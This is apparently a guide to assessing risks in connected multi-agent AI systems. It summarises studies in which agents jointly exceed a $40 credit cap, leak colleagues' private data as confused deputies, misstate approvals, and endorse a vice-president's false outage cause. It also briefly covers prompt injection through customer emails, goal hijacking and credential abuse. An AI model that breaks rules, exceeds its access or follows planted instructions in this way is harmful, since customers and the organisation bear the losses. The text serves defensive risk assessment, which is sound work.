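Connected agents can cause a loss even when every figure is right and each agent acts within its permissions. Suppose the retailer also has the stock agent send replacements for broken goods, and has a rule that a customer gets either a refund or a replacement, not both. A customer with a cracked kettle asks for both in separate emails. The refund agent pays $45 and the stock agent sends a new kettle. Together they have broken the rule, but a review of either agent's work alone would find nothing wrong.

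The problem is older than AI agents. *Local Allow, Global Deny*, a 2026 paper on agents' permissions, calls it a "compositional authorization failure" and treats it as a new form of the classical result that secure parts don't always make a secure whole. In October 2026, researchers at LMU Munich, Microsoft and the University of Notre Dame published a detailed test of such failures in simulated companies. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) also sets out a way to decide when the connection between agents caused a failure.

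### What counts as an interaction failure

Ma and colleagues define an interaction risk as the possibility of "a material property violation to which an interaction contributes". A property here is something the organisation needs to remain true, such as a cap on compensation. When the violation happens, they call it an interaction failure, and they use four criteria to identify one:

1. **Boundary.** An investigator can name the place where the agents' work meets, such as a handoff, a review or a series of payments to one customer.
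2. **Contribution.** What happened there caused the breach, made it worse, authorised it, or let it through despite a check that should have stopped it.
3. **Material effect.** The workflow really did break the rule, at the point where the rule matters.
4. **Evidence.** Particular steps in the run's log connect the boundary to the effect.

In the paper's main example, each service agent can credit a customer up to $20 without approval, but company policy caps the total at $40 per customer per quarter. In one run, payments of $15, $20 and $5 had already used up the $40. The billing agent looked up that total and paid another $10. The service recovery agent then saw a total of $50 and paid $15, which brought it to $65. Each payment was within the $20 limit, but the payments by different agents added up to $25 more than the cap, as the payment records show.

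Ma and colleagues count this run even though the billing agent knew what the customer had already received and so arguably broke the rule by itself. They accept that this was informed noncompliance, but a $10 credit broke the cap only when added to the other agents' payments. They would not count a single agent that exceeded its own $20 limit.

They also exclude an error that one agent passes on unchanged. If one agent invents a figure and the next repeats it with its source and caveats intact, only the first agent is at fault. The error becomes an interaction failure if, for example, the second agent records the figure as verified and this leads to a breach. Interaction failures therefore only partly overlap with cascading failures. The broken cap involved no cascade, since no agent passed a fault to another.

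These criteria would miss some breaches because they don't show up in the log of any one run. Suppose the retailer has a rule that a customer's postcode must not affect refunds. Each refund could look reasonable, and only a comparison of many claims would reveal that postcode had made a difference. *Local Allow, Global Deny* includes a proof that, for one class of rules like this, a monitor that checks runs one at a time and never flags a compliant run will detect no violations.

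### The five simulated workflows

Ma and colleagues list 13 interaction risks in five groups: repeated small actions, reviews, handoffs, delegation, and routing (choosing who does a task). The risks include pairs of agents that approve each other's requests with little scrutiny, and checks that every agent assumes another has done. They tested one risk from each group.

For each, they built a simulated workflow with roles, tools, documents and written policies, and ran the agents on ten models in turn. The models came from seven developers, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, and the selection varied slightly between workflows. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played outsiders such as the customer and judged results that a program could not check.

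| Workflow | What had to remain true | How often it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer credits | No customer receives more than $40 a quarter | 47 of 60 runs |
| Staff enquiry | Employees receive only information they are allowed to see | 70 of 90 runs |
| Discount request | The customer hears the true approval status | 38 of 150 runs |
| Contract review | The contract goes to the reviewer who can check it against company policy | 149 of 240 runs |
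| Outage review | The official cause matches the evidence | 45 of 120 runs in which a powerful vice-president gave the wrong cause |

The study analysed 1,158 runs, including outage reviews in which other people made the claim, a follow-up to those reviews, and tests of individual contract reviewers.

### How the agents broke the cap

The simulated customer contacted five service agents over 12 days and asked each for compensation without mentioning earlier payments. The $40 cap was in an employee handbook that the agents could search, but no software enforced it. The agents also had reasons to pay without checking the payment history. Looking it up took six simulated minutes, and the target for a whole ticket was six to ten minutes. A payment of $10 to $15 or more raised the customer satisfaction score.

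The total exceeded $40 in 48 of the 60 runs, and in 47 of these several agents had made payments, all within their own limits. Stronger pressure from managers made this kind of failure somewhat more common. It happened in 26 of 30 runs under strong pressure and 21 of 30 under mild pressure.

In 33 of the 48 runs, the agent whose payment crossed the cap could already see how much the customer had received. Only six had searched the policy, and only one mentioned the cap.

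Lowering the individual limits would not be a good solution. Five agents with $20 each can pay $100, so to guarantee the $40 cap, each limit would have to fall to $8. A single remedy of that size would not have satisfied the simulated customer. The company needs something that adds up the payments of all five agents.

Showing agents a running total may not be enough to keep them within a shared limit. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, allowed a team of three agents 20 commands between them for a task. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which is newer than any model Ma and colleagues tested. Without a live count, the team exceeded the limit in all five runs. When the agents could see a live count, the median number of commands fell from 70 to 29, but the team still exceeded the limit in four of five runs. The team never exceeded the limit when the software refused the 21st command. These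 are a few runs of one model on one task, but they suggest that a newer model does not remove the problem.

### How delegation loses the requester's permissions

In the staff enquiry workflow, an employee asks an assistant agent a planning question. The assistant can see only a public directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent in personnel, finance or security. The specialist can read the full record, and the assistant relays the specialist's answer to the employee. The employee never asks for private information, but in 70 of 90 runs the answer included some, such as a colleague's performance rating or a supplier's sealed bid.

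The specialist received the question without the employee's identity or permissions, so the request looked like one from a trusted colleague. Since 1988, computer security researchers have used the term "confused deputy" for a program with broad rights that uses them for someone who lacks them. The returns desk could have the same problem, because the refund agent can open any order. If a stranger emails about someone else's parcel and the intake agent passes the question on, the refund agent might reply with the buyer's address.

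The specialists could check by sending the assistant a question, and the reply would include who the employee was and which information that person could see. They sent questions in only six of the 90 runs, always about business matters such as which financial year applied, and never about what the employee was allowed to see. However, the tool's description said only that it sent a question to the other agent, so a model had no particular reason to expect an answer about permissions.

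The count of 70 depends on the method used to detect disclosures. A search for exact markers planted in the records found only 32. The judge model found 70 because it also recognised paraphrases, and a check against a list of telltale phrases gave the same result as the judge in 84 of the 90 runs, so 70 is probably more accurate. In the 30 personnel runs, the specialists never let a salary through to the employee, but they let performance ratings through in 21. They may have relied on a general idea of what is private instead of the company's own rules.

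Agents can also lose ordinary information when they delegate. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, a 2026 test of agents in specialised company roles, found that agents often failed to delegate a task, left out details the next agent needed, or delegated before the work was ready.

### Lost caveats, deadlines and powerful colleagues

The discount workflow begins with a meeting at which a finance manager personally leans towards an 18% discount. The pricing committee, which has to approve it, has not received a request. Six agents turn the meeting into a summary, a customer record, a forecast and an email to the customer. Of 146 first summaries, 137 left out that this was one person's tentative view. The customer record then made the problem worse, because none of the four options in its status field fitted the situation. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the company had approved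 the discount or submitted it for approval.

More detailed records did not help. When Ma and colleagues added four fields about approval to the records, 12 of 30 runs ended in a false email, compared with 9 of 30 before. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers suggest that agents may take a completed approval field as evidence that someone has done the review.

In the contract workflow, a coordinator chose among three reviewers based on what each said about its ability and speed. Only the legal agent could read the policies needed to spot the most serious defect, a clause that let subcontractors handle data in any country. But the legal agent estimated that its review would take several days, and the deadline was 12 hours. The coordinator chose another reviewer in 149 of 240 runs. The legal agent caught the clause in about 84% of its reviews, while the general analyst,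 the most common choice, caught it in about 35%. When the researchers relaxed the coordinator's deadline, wrong choices fell from 23 of 30 runs to 6 of 30.

The outage workflow tested whether a colleague's rank affects a review. A colleague told the reviewing agent that an outside supplier had caused an outage, although the logs showed that an internal change had caused it. The official report blamed the supplier in 24 of 120 cases when the colleague was a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance rating, compared with 2 of 120 when the colleague was an intern.

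Reviewers rarely hid their conclusions. They investigated less when the vice-president made the claim, and those who didn't investigate believed it. In the 480 runs of the main experiment, 42 reviewers opened none of the relevant records. All 42 privately reached a wrong conclusion, and 37 officially blamed the supplier. Of the 438 who opened a relevant record, only two officially blamed the supplier. A follow-up with 48 runs suggested that power over the reviewer matters more than a senior title, but it was too small to rule out chance.

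### How far the errors travelled

The number of errors that got through depended heavily on the workflow. In the staff enquiry, the assistant passed on 70 of the specialists' 73 disclosures. In the discount workflow, incorrect information appeared during a handoff in 96 runs, and later agents caught it in 60 of them before it reached the customer. The 38 false emails are a separate measure, not a count of the remaining 36 runs. The sales agent, which decided whether to send the email, made 35 of the 60 catches.

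In the contract workflow, only six of the 240 runs failed at every stage through to approval. Reviewers fully identified the serious defect in 75 runs. In another 126 they did not, but the summary still contained some warning of risk. The remaining 39 summaries had no warning, but the approval agent still stopped 33 of those contracts.

These results suggest that some dependents are more likely than others to accept an error, whereas the spread formula gives them all the same chance. An assistant that only forwards an answer seems to let nearly every error through, while an agent that must decide whether to send or sign something can stop many of them. The workflows differ in other ways too, so the agents' roles may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that the error rate it measures at one handoff applies to the others.

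A low rate of final failures can also hide a weak process. Someone who counted only bad approvals would find six in 240 and miss the 149 contracts that went to a reviewer without access to the policies. If the approval agent later became less careful, many more errors could get through.

### Whether a better model would help

In four of the workflows, all ten models produced the main failure at least once. In the outage review, six of the ten blamed the supplier. No model was safest on every risk, and their ranking could change between workflows. GPT-5.6 Terra broke the cap in two of six runs, while GPT-5.5 broke it in all six. But Terra disclosed restricted information in six of nine runs, compared with three for GPT-5.5. Llama 3.3 70B disclosed it in one of nine runs but sent the contract to the wrong reviewer in 21 of 24.

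With only 6 to 24 runs per model and risk, chance could produce some of these reversals. Ma and colleagues simulated that possibility and found that the rankings still agreed less than expected if the models had the same order of safety on every risk. A retailer that chose a model for its good record on disclosures could therefore do badly on routing. Microsoft has also reported that an individual agent's reliability does not predict how a network of agents will behave.

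None of the ten models came from Anthropic or Google, but a similar test included models from both. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, gave each agent only its own department's data rules. In one of their examples, a research agent logs a repair to "Titan", a secret project, and a marketing agent mentions it in an email to customers. Across 160 risky cases, the rate at which agents broke a company-wide rule ranged from 13.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.5% for GPT-5.4-mini, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 21.2%. Model choice clearly matters, although Wu and Gong note that the more cautious models also complete less of the work.

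Newer Anthropic models have trouble with shared resources too. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), agents served different users who shared a computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent handling everyone's requests achieved 64%. These scores measure how well the agents used the budget, and a team can use a budget badly without breaking any rule.

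Good behaviour by one agent may not carry over to a team either. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a 2026 study of simulated consultancies and software firms, found that teams scored higher than single agents on business goals but lower on ethics. One reason was that a single agent sometimes refused a harmful request, while agents in a team improved on the first proposal and were less likely to end with a refusal.

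### Repairing the workflows

Ma and colleagues also tested whether changing a workflow could prevent it from failing. One AI agent examined the logs and proposed a repair, another made the change, and a third reviewed it. The researchers then ran each repaired workflow 20 times with the same model and task.

The repaired payment system added up the customer's credits for the quarter and refused any that would take the total above $40. For the staff enquiry, each delegated question had to include the employee's identity and a list of the information that person could see. In one rerun, the software rejected three requests that lacked these details, and the assistant answered from the public directory instead.

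The target failure occurred in 3 of the 100 runs, all three in the discount workflow. This is encouraging, but the five results are not equally strong:

- **Customer credits:** This is fairly good evidence. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol for all the retests, and it had broken the cap in two of six runs before the repair. It then broke it in none of 20, although 20 runs can't show that the true rate is zero.
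- **Outage review:** The repaired workflow never blamed the supplier. Two closely related models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had never done so even without a repair, so this result says little about whether the repair was necessary.
- **Contract review:** The repaired workflow referred all 20 contracts to someone else instead of signing them. That was correct, because all 20 were defective, but it doesn't show that the workflow would still sign a sound contract.

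GPT-5.6 Sol also served as the judge and the auditor, so the retests are less independent than if different models had filled those roles. The audits still found 30 further problems in the repaired runs. Ma and colleagues classified 14 as other interaction risks, 14 as operational failures and two as unproven. In the credit workflow, for example, the finance agent rejected a payment and another agent then made it under its own $20 limit. The total stayed below the cap, so the repair worked as designed, but the finance agent's refusal had no effect.

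A shared check also has to count what the rule limits. In an early trial, Heng added a guard that counted entries in an internal ledger, but the rule limited commands. The guard made no difference, and the teams issued between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20.

### How realistic the tests are

Ma and colleagues invented these workflows to expose particular failures, so a 78% failure rate on the cap does not mean 78% of real companies' agents would exceed one. A company whose payment system already totals each customer's credits might never see this failure. The researchers call the staff enquiry setup a "vulnerable configuration". The specialist had a tool that returned the whole record, instructions that favoured complete answers, and reason to trust the assistant.

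These conditions are plausible, however. Knight Capital also had a limit that no software enforced, and the agents broke the cap in 21 of 30 runs even under mild pressure.

The large number of runs can also make the evidence look broader than it is. All 240 routing runs used the same contract, and all the outage reviews concerned the same incident. Repeating the tests with ten models shows that the failure isn't limited to one model, but a different contract, perhaps with a more obvious defect, could produce a very different failure rate.

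## How can an organisation find these risks in its own systems?

Failure rates from simulated companies can't tell the retailer whether its own payment system adds up each customer's refunds. To find out, someone has to work out what the retailer's agents can affect and compare that with what the retailer intended. For four agents, a spreadsheet and a large sheet of paper are enough. The work has six steps:

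1. List every agent, with its owner, purpose and intended scope.
2. Draw a graph of the agents, credentials, tools and data.
3. Follow the permission links to get each agent's reach, and subtract its intended scope.
4. Follow the data links to see what each output can affect, and mark loops and shared models.
5. Write down the rules that depend on several agents.
6. Turn each gap into an entry in the risk register, the list in which an organisation records its risks and who is responsible for them.

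### Listing the agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the current edition of guidance for companies from Singapore's government agency IMDA, warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. It advises companies to give every agent its own identity, make someone accountable for it, and track all the identities in one system.

The retailer should ask managers which agents they have, and also check its bills from model suppliers, the accounts that its software uses to log in, and suppliers' notes on recent updates. These checks are needed because managers may not know that a product they bought contains an agent. Suppose the search shows that the helpdesk product, which stores customers' emails, has gained an agent that merges customer records it classifies as duplicates.

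| Agent | Owner | Purpose | Intended scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Customer service | Turn emails into refund requests | Read the returns mailbox, send requests to the refund agent |
| Refund | Finance | Pay valid claims | Read the claim and its order, pay up to $100 |
| Reporting | Finance | Write the daily figures | Read refund and sales records, write the report |
| Stock | Warehouse | Replace returned goods | Read the report, order replacements |
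| Merging (in the helpdesk product) | Nobody | Combine duplicate records | Not written down |

The merging agent can change customer records, but nobody at the retailer is responsible for it or has decided which records it may merge. The retailer can record this as a finding before anyone draws a map.

The intended scope should name specific actions and data. If the refund agent's entry read "resolve customers' complaints", changing a name to get a payment through would arguably be part of the job, and the later steps wouldn't reveal a problem. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because their requirements are difficult to state precisely. If an owner can't describe an agent's scope in a line or two, they may have given it too many jobs.

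### Drawing the graph

The graph needs two kinds of link. Permission links run from an agent to its credentials, from each credential to the tools it gives access to, and from each tool to the data it can read or change. They also run from an agent to any other agent that acts on its requests. A data link runs from one component to another when the second reads data that the first writes.

The refund agent has these permission links:

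- refund agent → its account → payment system → pay up to $100 at a time
- refund agent → its account → order database → read any order
- refund agent → its account → customer database → read and edit any record
- customer database → a note in one record → warehouse password → warehouse system

The assessor should copy permissions from the systems that enforce them. For example, the refund agent's design document may mention only refunds, while the customer database also allows the agent's account to edit records. The assessor should also show each tool's actions separately, because a single box for the customer database would not distinguish reading a record from rewriting it.

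An organisation can find the warehouse link by searching for passwords and tokens in the text its agents can read. PocketOS might have found its token with excessive permissions this way, but only if the search had covered files unrelated to the agent's task.

The main data links form one long path:

customer's email → intake agent → refund request → refund agent → refund record → reporting agent → daily report → stock agent → supplier order → next day's report

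The path continues past the supplier order because, in this example, the reporting agent counts stock orders as a sign of demand.

### Comparing reach with intended scope

To find an agent's reach, the assessor starts at the agent and follows every permission link until no new actions or data turn up. The gap is everything within that reach that the inventory does not list as intended.

| Agent | Reach outside its intended scope |
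|---|---|
| Intake | Edits to customer records, by way of the refund agent |
| Refund | Edits to customer records, orders unrelated to the claim, the warehouse system, and more than $100 on one order by paying twice |
| Reporting | None through permission links |
| Stock | Orders of any size, if its purchasing account has no limit |
| Merging | Unknown until someone writes down its scope |

The intake agent's entry is easy to miss because its own account can't access the customer database. But it can send the refund agent a request that leads to an edit. Since anyone can email the intake agent, a stranger could change customer records through these two agents. IMDA recommends a similar exercise called taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system.

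The retailer will have to leave some gaps, such as the refund agent's ability to open any order, but it should still record them. A complete list of actions is impossible for agents with web access, so the entry for the model that sent the false police tip would have to name a kind of action, such as "submit any public form".

### Following the data

The reporting agent has no gap in its permissions, but the stock agent uses its figures to decide what to buy. The assessor finds effects like this by following each agent's output forwards along the data links. The intake agent's requests can affect the other three returns-desk agents. The refund agent's records can affect the reporting and stock agents, which also affect each other.

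That last pair forms a loop, which an assessor can spot by following the links from either agent back to itself. If the report left out stock orders, the desk would be a one-way chain, and ρ, which measures amplification in Xie and colleagues' contagion equation, would be 0. Including them raises ρ to 1, so an error can grow at first if an agent is more likely to pass it on in a round than to drop it.

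The assessor should also write the name and version of the language model beside each agent, circle the agents that share one, and mark shared data and safeguards in the same way. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery malfunction in 2013 that produced smoke. A system of fans and valves should have removed the smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move. A list of parts would have included both the battery and the smoke system, but it would not have shown that a battery malfunction could disable the smoke system.

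### Writing down shared rules

Agents can break a shared rule without any of them leaving its intended scope, so comparing each agent's reach with its scope won't reveal the problem. The assessor should also look for places where two or more agents affect the same customer, order or budget, and can use the 13 interaction risks in *EAIR* as prompts for this search.

Doshi and colleagues offer a more systematic way to find such rules. They list everyone the system affects, ask what each person values, and turn each value into a possible loss. In their example, an agent resolves calendar clashes. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room. It then emails colleagues about the change, including details of the appointment. No attacker is involved, and every tool works correctly. An assessor who had asked what the user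 valued would have listed privacy, then looked for any way that details of private events could end up in outgoing emails.

For the returns desk, the rules might be these:

| Rule | Agents that can affect it | What checks it now |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's refunds total no more than $300 a quarter without approval | Intake, refund, merging | Nothing; the payment system checks single payments |
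| A customer gets a refund or a replacement, not both | Refund, stock | Nothing |
| A reply contains only the customer's own data | Intake, refund | Written instructions |
| Replacement orders do not exceed the number of broken goods | All four on the desk | Nothing |

The merging agent can affect the refund limit even though it makes no payments. If it wrongly combines two people's records, one person's refunds count against the other's limit. The refund agent can also change a customer's refund total by changing the name or account number on a record. So a program that added up refunds by customer would depend on data the agents can alter.

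A rule should be precise enough for a program to check. For a calendar agent, Doshi and colleagues turned "promptly notify all other attendees" into a requirement that one email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event. They then described the agent's tools in Alloy, a language for modelling software, and had its analyser try every sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the model had no rules, but found none once the rules were added. That is a strong result for the model they wrote, but it doesn't cover any tool or data label they left out.

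### Two finished entries

Each gap, loop and unchecked rule now becomes an entry in the risk register. Here are two for the returns desk.

| | The refund agent edits a customer record | An intake error reaches stock orders and returns through the daily report |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | The agent changes a name, address or other detail while settling a claim. | The intake agent gives the wrong reason for a return, and later agents act on it. |
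| Path | Refund agent → its account → customer database | Intake → refund → reporting → stock → reporting |
| Possible causes | The agent works around a mismatched name, a customer's email contains a planted instruction, or staff start sending address changes. | An email is ambiguous, or a supplier updates the model. |
| Consequences | A parcel goes to a stranger, or a false claim passes the name check. | The retailer buys unwanted stock, and the orders inflate the next day's demand figure. |
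| Existing controls | The database logs edits, but nobody reviews them. | Staff compare refunds with orders, which would not reveal a wrong reason. |
| Still to find out | How many edits has the agent made, and can staff restore the old details? | How often is the reason wrong, and how strongly do orders respond to the report? |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Operations director, who can change all four agents |

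The existing controls in the second column would miss the error because every refund can be correct even when the label is wrong. Suppose in 40 of the day's 2,000 claims, the intake agent labels a kettle "broken" when the customer had changed their mind. The refund is $45 either way, but the reporting agent counts 40 extra broken kettles, and the stock agent orders 40 replacements.

The next day, the report includes those 40 kettles as demand. If the stock agent orders one kettle for every two added to demand, it buys 20 more, plus 40 for that day's mislabelled returns. Mistaken orders rise from 40 a day to 60, then 70, and approach 80. An error in 2% of claims has caused all of them, and by then half of each day's total comes from the loop.

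If the retailer split this into one entry for wrong labels and another for excess stock, both might look minor.

### Four ways a refund can go wrong

A map shows only the links that exist, but sometimes the problem is a missing link. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can help find it. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, such as a person or program, acts on a process and receives feedback about the results. Accidents can happen when the controller takes the wrong action for the circumstances, even if no part has broken.

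STPA has four steps. The analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, draws the controllers with their actions and feedback, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out why each might occur. For one refund on a cracked $45 kettle, two hazards are enough: the customer gets more than the retailer owes (H1), or gets nothing despite a valid claim (H2). Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a control action can be unsafe.

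| Type | Applied to the refund | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Someone does not take the action | The refund agent does not pay when the claim is valid. | H2 |
| Someone takes the action | The refund agent pays while a replacement kettle is on its way. | H1 |
| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | The refund agent pays before it has matched the email to an order. | H1 |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The finance team leaves a temporary $250 limit in place after a sale. | H1 |

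The fourth type applies only to actions that last for some time. A single payment does not last, so the example is the finance team's decision to raise the limit, which stays in force until someone reverses it. An analyst who looked only at the refund agent would have left that row empty.

The analyst has to name the circumstances that make each action unsafe, since a payment that was always wrong would not be in the design. For example, they would write "the refund agent pays while a replacement is on its way" rather than "the refund agent pays too much", which gives only a result and no circumstances to investigate.

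The investigation then shows that the refund agent pays because it has no information about the stock agent's shipments. The assessor could have checked every arrow on the map without noticing this missing connection.

Leveson and Thomas also advise keeping an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because STPA considers the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work. New safeguards need analysis too. If the retailer blocked second refunds on an order, for instance, the block could stop a valid claim for another item. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with machine-learning parts, repeats the process after adding a controller.

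The method can produce a lot of documentation. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with 5 components and 20 control actions could yield 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios that lead to losses. At the same rate, six control actions at the returns desk would yield 24 unsafe actions and 96 scenarios. The retailer could start with the actions that move money or change records.

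A language model can draft much of this material, but it can introduce errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such drafting tools. The hazards it identifies include a report released with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A retailer that used one of these tools should add it to the inventory.

### Starting from single components

Many engineers would instead begin with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the components, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects on the rest of the system. At the returns desk, they might note that the payment system's confirmation could get lost, so the refund agent pays again. They might also note that the order database could return an old record, or that the reporting agent could write a wrong figure.

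FMEA is well suited to these failures and can find the start of a cascade, as in the example of the wrong figure. It has more trouble with the refund and replacement for the same kettle, because the payment system, the refund agent and the stock agent all did what their designers wanted, which leaves no failed component to put in the table.

Leveson and Thomas illustrate the problem with car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The ferries moved the cars with their engines off, so the cars were disabled and blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived, even though both the devices and the ferries worked as designed.

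According to Leveson and Thomas, studying a system's parts separately works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops, and interact in ways that can be examined in pairs. The returns desk fails to meet at least two of these conditions, because its agents depend on one another's output and two of them form a loop.

Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison, STPA found all the problems the older methods found and many others, at much lower cost. They are pioneers of STPA, so they are not neutral, and the 320 scenarios suggest that even STPA can be expensive. The retailer could use both methods, with FMEA for databases and tools that fail in familiar ways and STPA for payments and orders that depend on several agents.

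### Singapore's framework

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework helps with deciding whether a job suits an agent at all. It lists factors that affect the likely damage and factors that affect the likelihood of a problem, and counts access to external systems under both. Applied to two of the retailer's agents, they look like this:

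| Factor | Refund agent | Stock agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Low, since it pays money | Higher, since extra kettles may sell |
| Sensitive data | Names, addresses and orders | None |
| External systems | Customers' emails, through the intake agent | Suppliers' ordering systems |
| Scope of actions | Pays refunds and edits records | Places orders |
| Reversibility | The retailer can ask for the money back | The retailer may be able to cancel |
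| Autonomy | Chooses its steps for each claim | Chooses how much to order |
| Task complexity | Several checks per claim | One decision from one report |
| Outside provider | Uses a supplier's language model | Uses a supplier's language model |
| System complexity | Connected to three other agents | Connected to three other agents, and in a loop |

On most of these factors the stock agent looks safer. The loop appears under only one factor, system complexity, which IMDA added in version 1.5. IMDA doesn't weight or score the factors, so an assessor who counted rows could easily put the stock agent near the bottom of the list.

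The new version also describes risks that arise among several agents. IMDA's example of a cascade is similar to the returns desk example, with an invented inventory figure leading later steps to order too much or too little stock. Other examples include a support agent that offers refunds while a revenue agent blocks them, and pricing agents at different companies that drift towards higher prices without being told to collude. IMDA says that researchers are still studying how far these risks differ in kind from those of a single agent. IMDA cites Reid and colleagues' guide for the list, so the overlap between the two documents isn't independent confirmation.

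IMDA includes a case study from Dayos, a company that sells automation software and uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a sample of these is audited later. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

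This is a practical way to sort a long list of actions, but it considers each type separately. For example, Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but resetting a password again doesn't undo what an intruder read in the meantime.

The framework's chapter on assessing risk lists what companies should consider, but gives less help with tracing a path through their own systems. For taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system, IMDA refers them to separate guidance from Singapore's cyber security agency. Companies could use this method to trace a customer's email as far as a stock order, but not to trace an arithmetic mistake by the reporting agent, because no untrusted data would be involved.

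### OWASP's list

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces OWASP's list of ten major risks for agents, released in December 2025. The risks range from hijacked goals and poisoned memory to rogue agents. An assessor can check where on the map each one could happen.

The entry on identity and privilege abuse covers agents that use credentials to operate far beyond their intended scope. *OWASP ASI03*, a summary by PointGuard AI, which sells protection for agents, gives patterns to look for. An agent with broad rights may hand all of them to a helper with a narrow task. An agent may keep a credential in memory, and a later session may misuse it. An agent with few rights may relay a plausible instruction to one with more, which is called the confused deputy problem.

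The entry on cascading failures covers how a fault spreads and grows. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* includes agents that reinforce a failure by relying on each other's outputs, which fits the reporting and stock agents. It also includes a bad software release that reaches every connected agent. In an example from Giskard (2025), another company that sells testing for AI, an attacker gets a market analysis agent to inflate risk limits, so trading agents take larger positions.

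According to Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson from a security company, this entry covers only the spread of a fault. The original fault usually belongs in another category, such as poisoned memory, a compromised supplier or forged messages. The retailer's cascade started with a mislabelled kettle, which is none of these, so an assessor who searched only for attacks could miss it.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks are "not theoretical". Their introduction cites an incident for six of them, but not for privilege abuse or cascading failures. The later PocketOS incident is a clear case of privilege abuse, because an agent used a credential for something outside its task.

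None of the ten titles describes agents that each follow their own limits but together break a shared one, or an agent whose job grows in the months after approval. The retailer would find those problems by using its list of shared rules and by comparing the dated inventory with what each agent now does. The retailer also can't use a top ten written for all organisations to work out which of the ten risks matters most on its returns desk.

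### What a map cannot find

A map is out of date as soon as an agent makes a new connection. Adversa AI, a security company, points out that agents can form links to new tools, data and other agents while they run. The retailer's agents might form a link that nobody designed if the refund agent leaves a note in a customer's record and the merging agent copies it into another record that the refund agent reads a month later. The retailer can compare the map with the agents' logs and add any missing connections, but the logs contain only the routes that agents have already taken.

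Unregistered agents are even harder to find. IMDA discusses OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through chat applications such as Telegram and Slack. An employee could install it on a work laptop and let it answer customers' emails. Because it would use the employee's own login, the retailer's systems would record its actions as the employee's, and it wouldn't appear on any supplier's bill. The retailer might find out about it only by asking staff, who will be more honest if the answer doesn't get them into trouble.

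Agents outside the company can also affect the returns desk. A customer might use one to write claims, or a supplier might use one to negotiate with the stock agent. IMDA notes that outcomes are harder to test for and anticipate when agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if a company can't inspect the other system. It suggests asking providers of bought agents what their agents can do, how they handle data, and whether they log tool calls. But a customer has no reason to answer such questions, and a supplier may answer them and then change its agent the next day. If the changed agent offered a discount on 500 kettles, the stock agent could accept even though nothing on the retailer's map had changed.

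## How can likelihood and damage be estimated?

The retailer's risk register lists the refund agent's edits to customer records, but not yet how many there are or what they cost. The retailer has to measure both in its own systems, preferably before an error reaches a customer.

Reid and colleagues consider the science of AI assessment immature, with no established standards for judging what a language model can do or how it may fail. They therefore advise organisations to combine several kinds of evidence when estimating likelihood and damage, and to expose agents to real work gradually.

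### Testing in stages

The guide has four stages of testing, which could look like this for the refund agent:

1. In simple simulations, testers give the agent invented claims and watch how it handles them. For example, one customer might ask twice for the same refund.
2. In a sandbox, the agent works on realistic claims in an isolated copy of the retailer's systems, where payments have no effect.
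3. In a pilot, the agent handles 100 real claims a day, and an employee approves each payment.
4. In full use, the agent handles all 2,000 claims a day. Staff monitor it for known failures and have a way to report new ones.

If the agent pays each claim once, the most it could pay out in a day rises from nothing in the sandbox to $10,000 in the pilot and $200,000 in full use. Finding a serious fault during the pilot is therefore much cheaper than finding it in full use.

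Reid and colleagues warn that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide problems that will appear later. If an employee corrected three wrong payments a day without reporting them, an error rate of 3% would look like zero. The retailer can avoid this by recording what the agent proposes before anyone corrects it.

### What each method measures

A simulation runs the real agents in an artificial environment with the messages, databases and controls they would normally use. Reid and colleagues call it the "workhorse" of testing before deployment, because an agent's behaviour depends on what has already happened. A single test email would not reveal that the refund agent stores a bad note and follows it a week later. Testers can also rerun the simulated week with one change, such as an unreliable order database, and compare the results.

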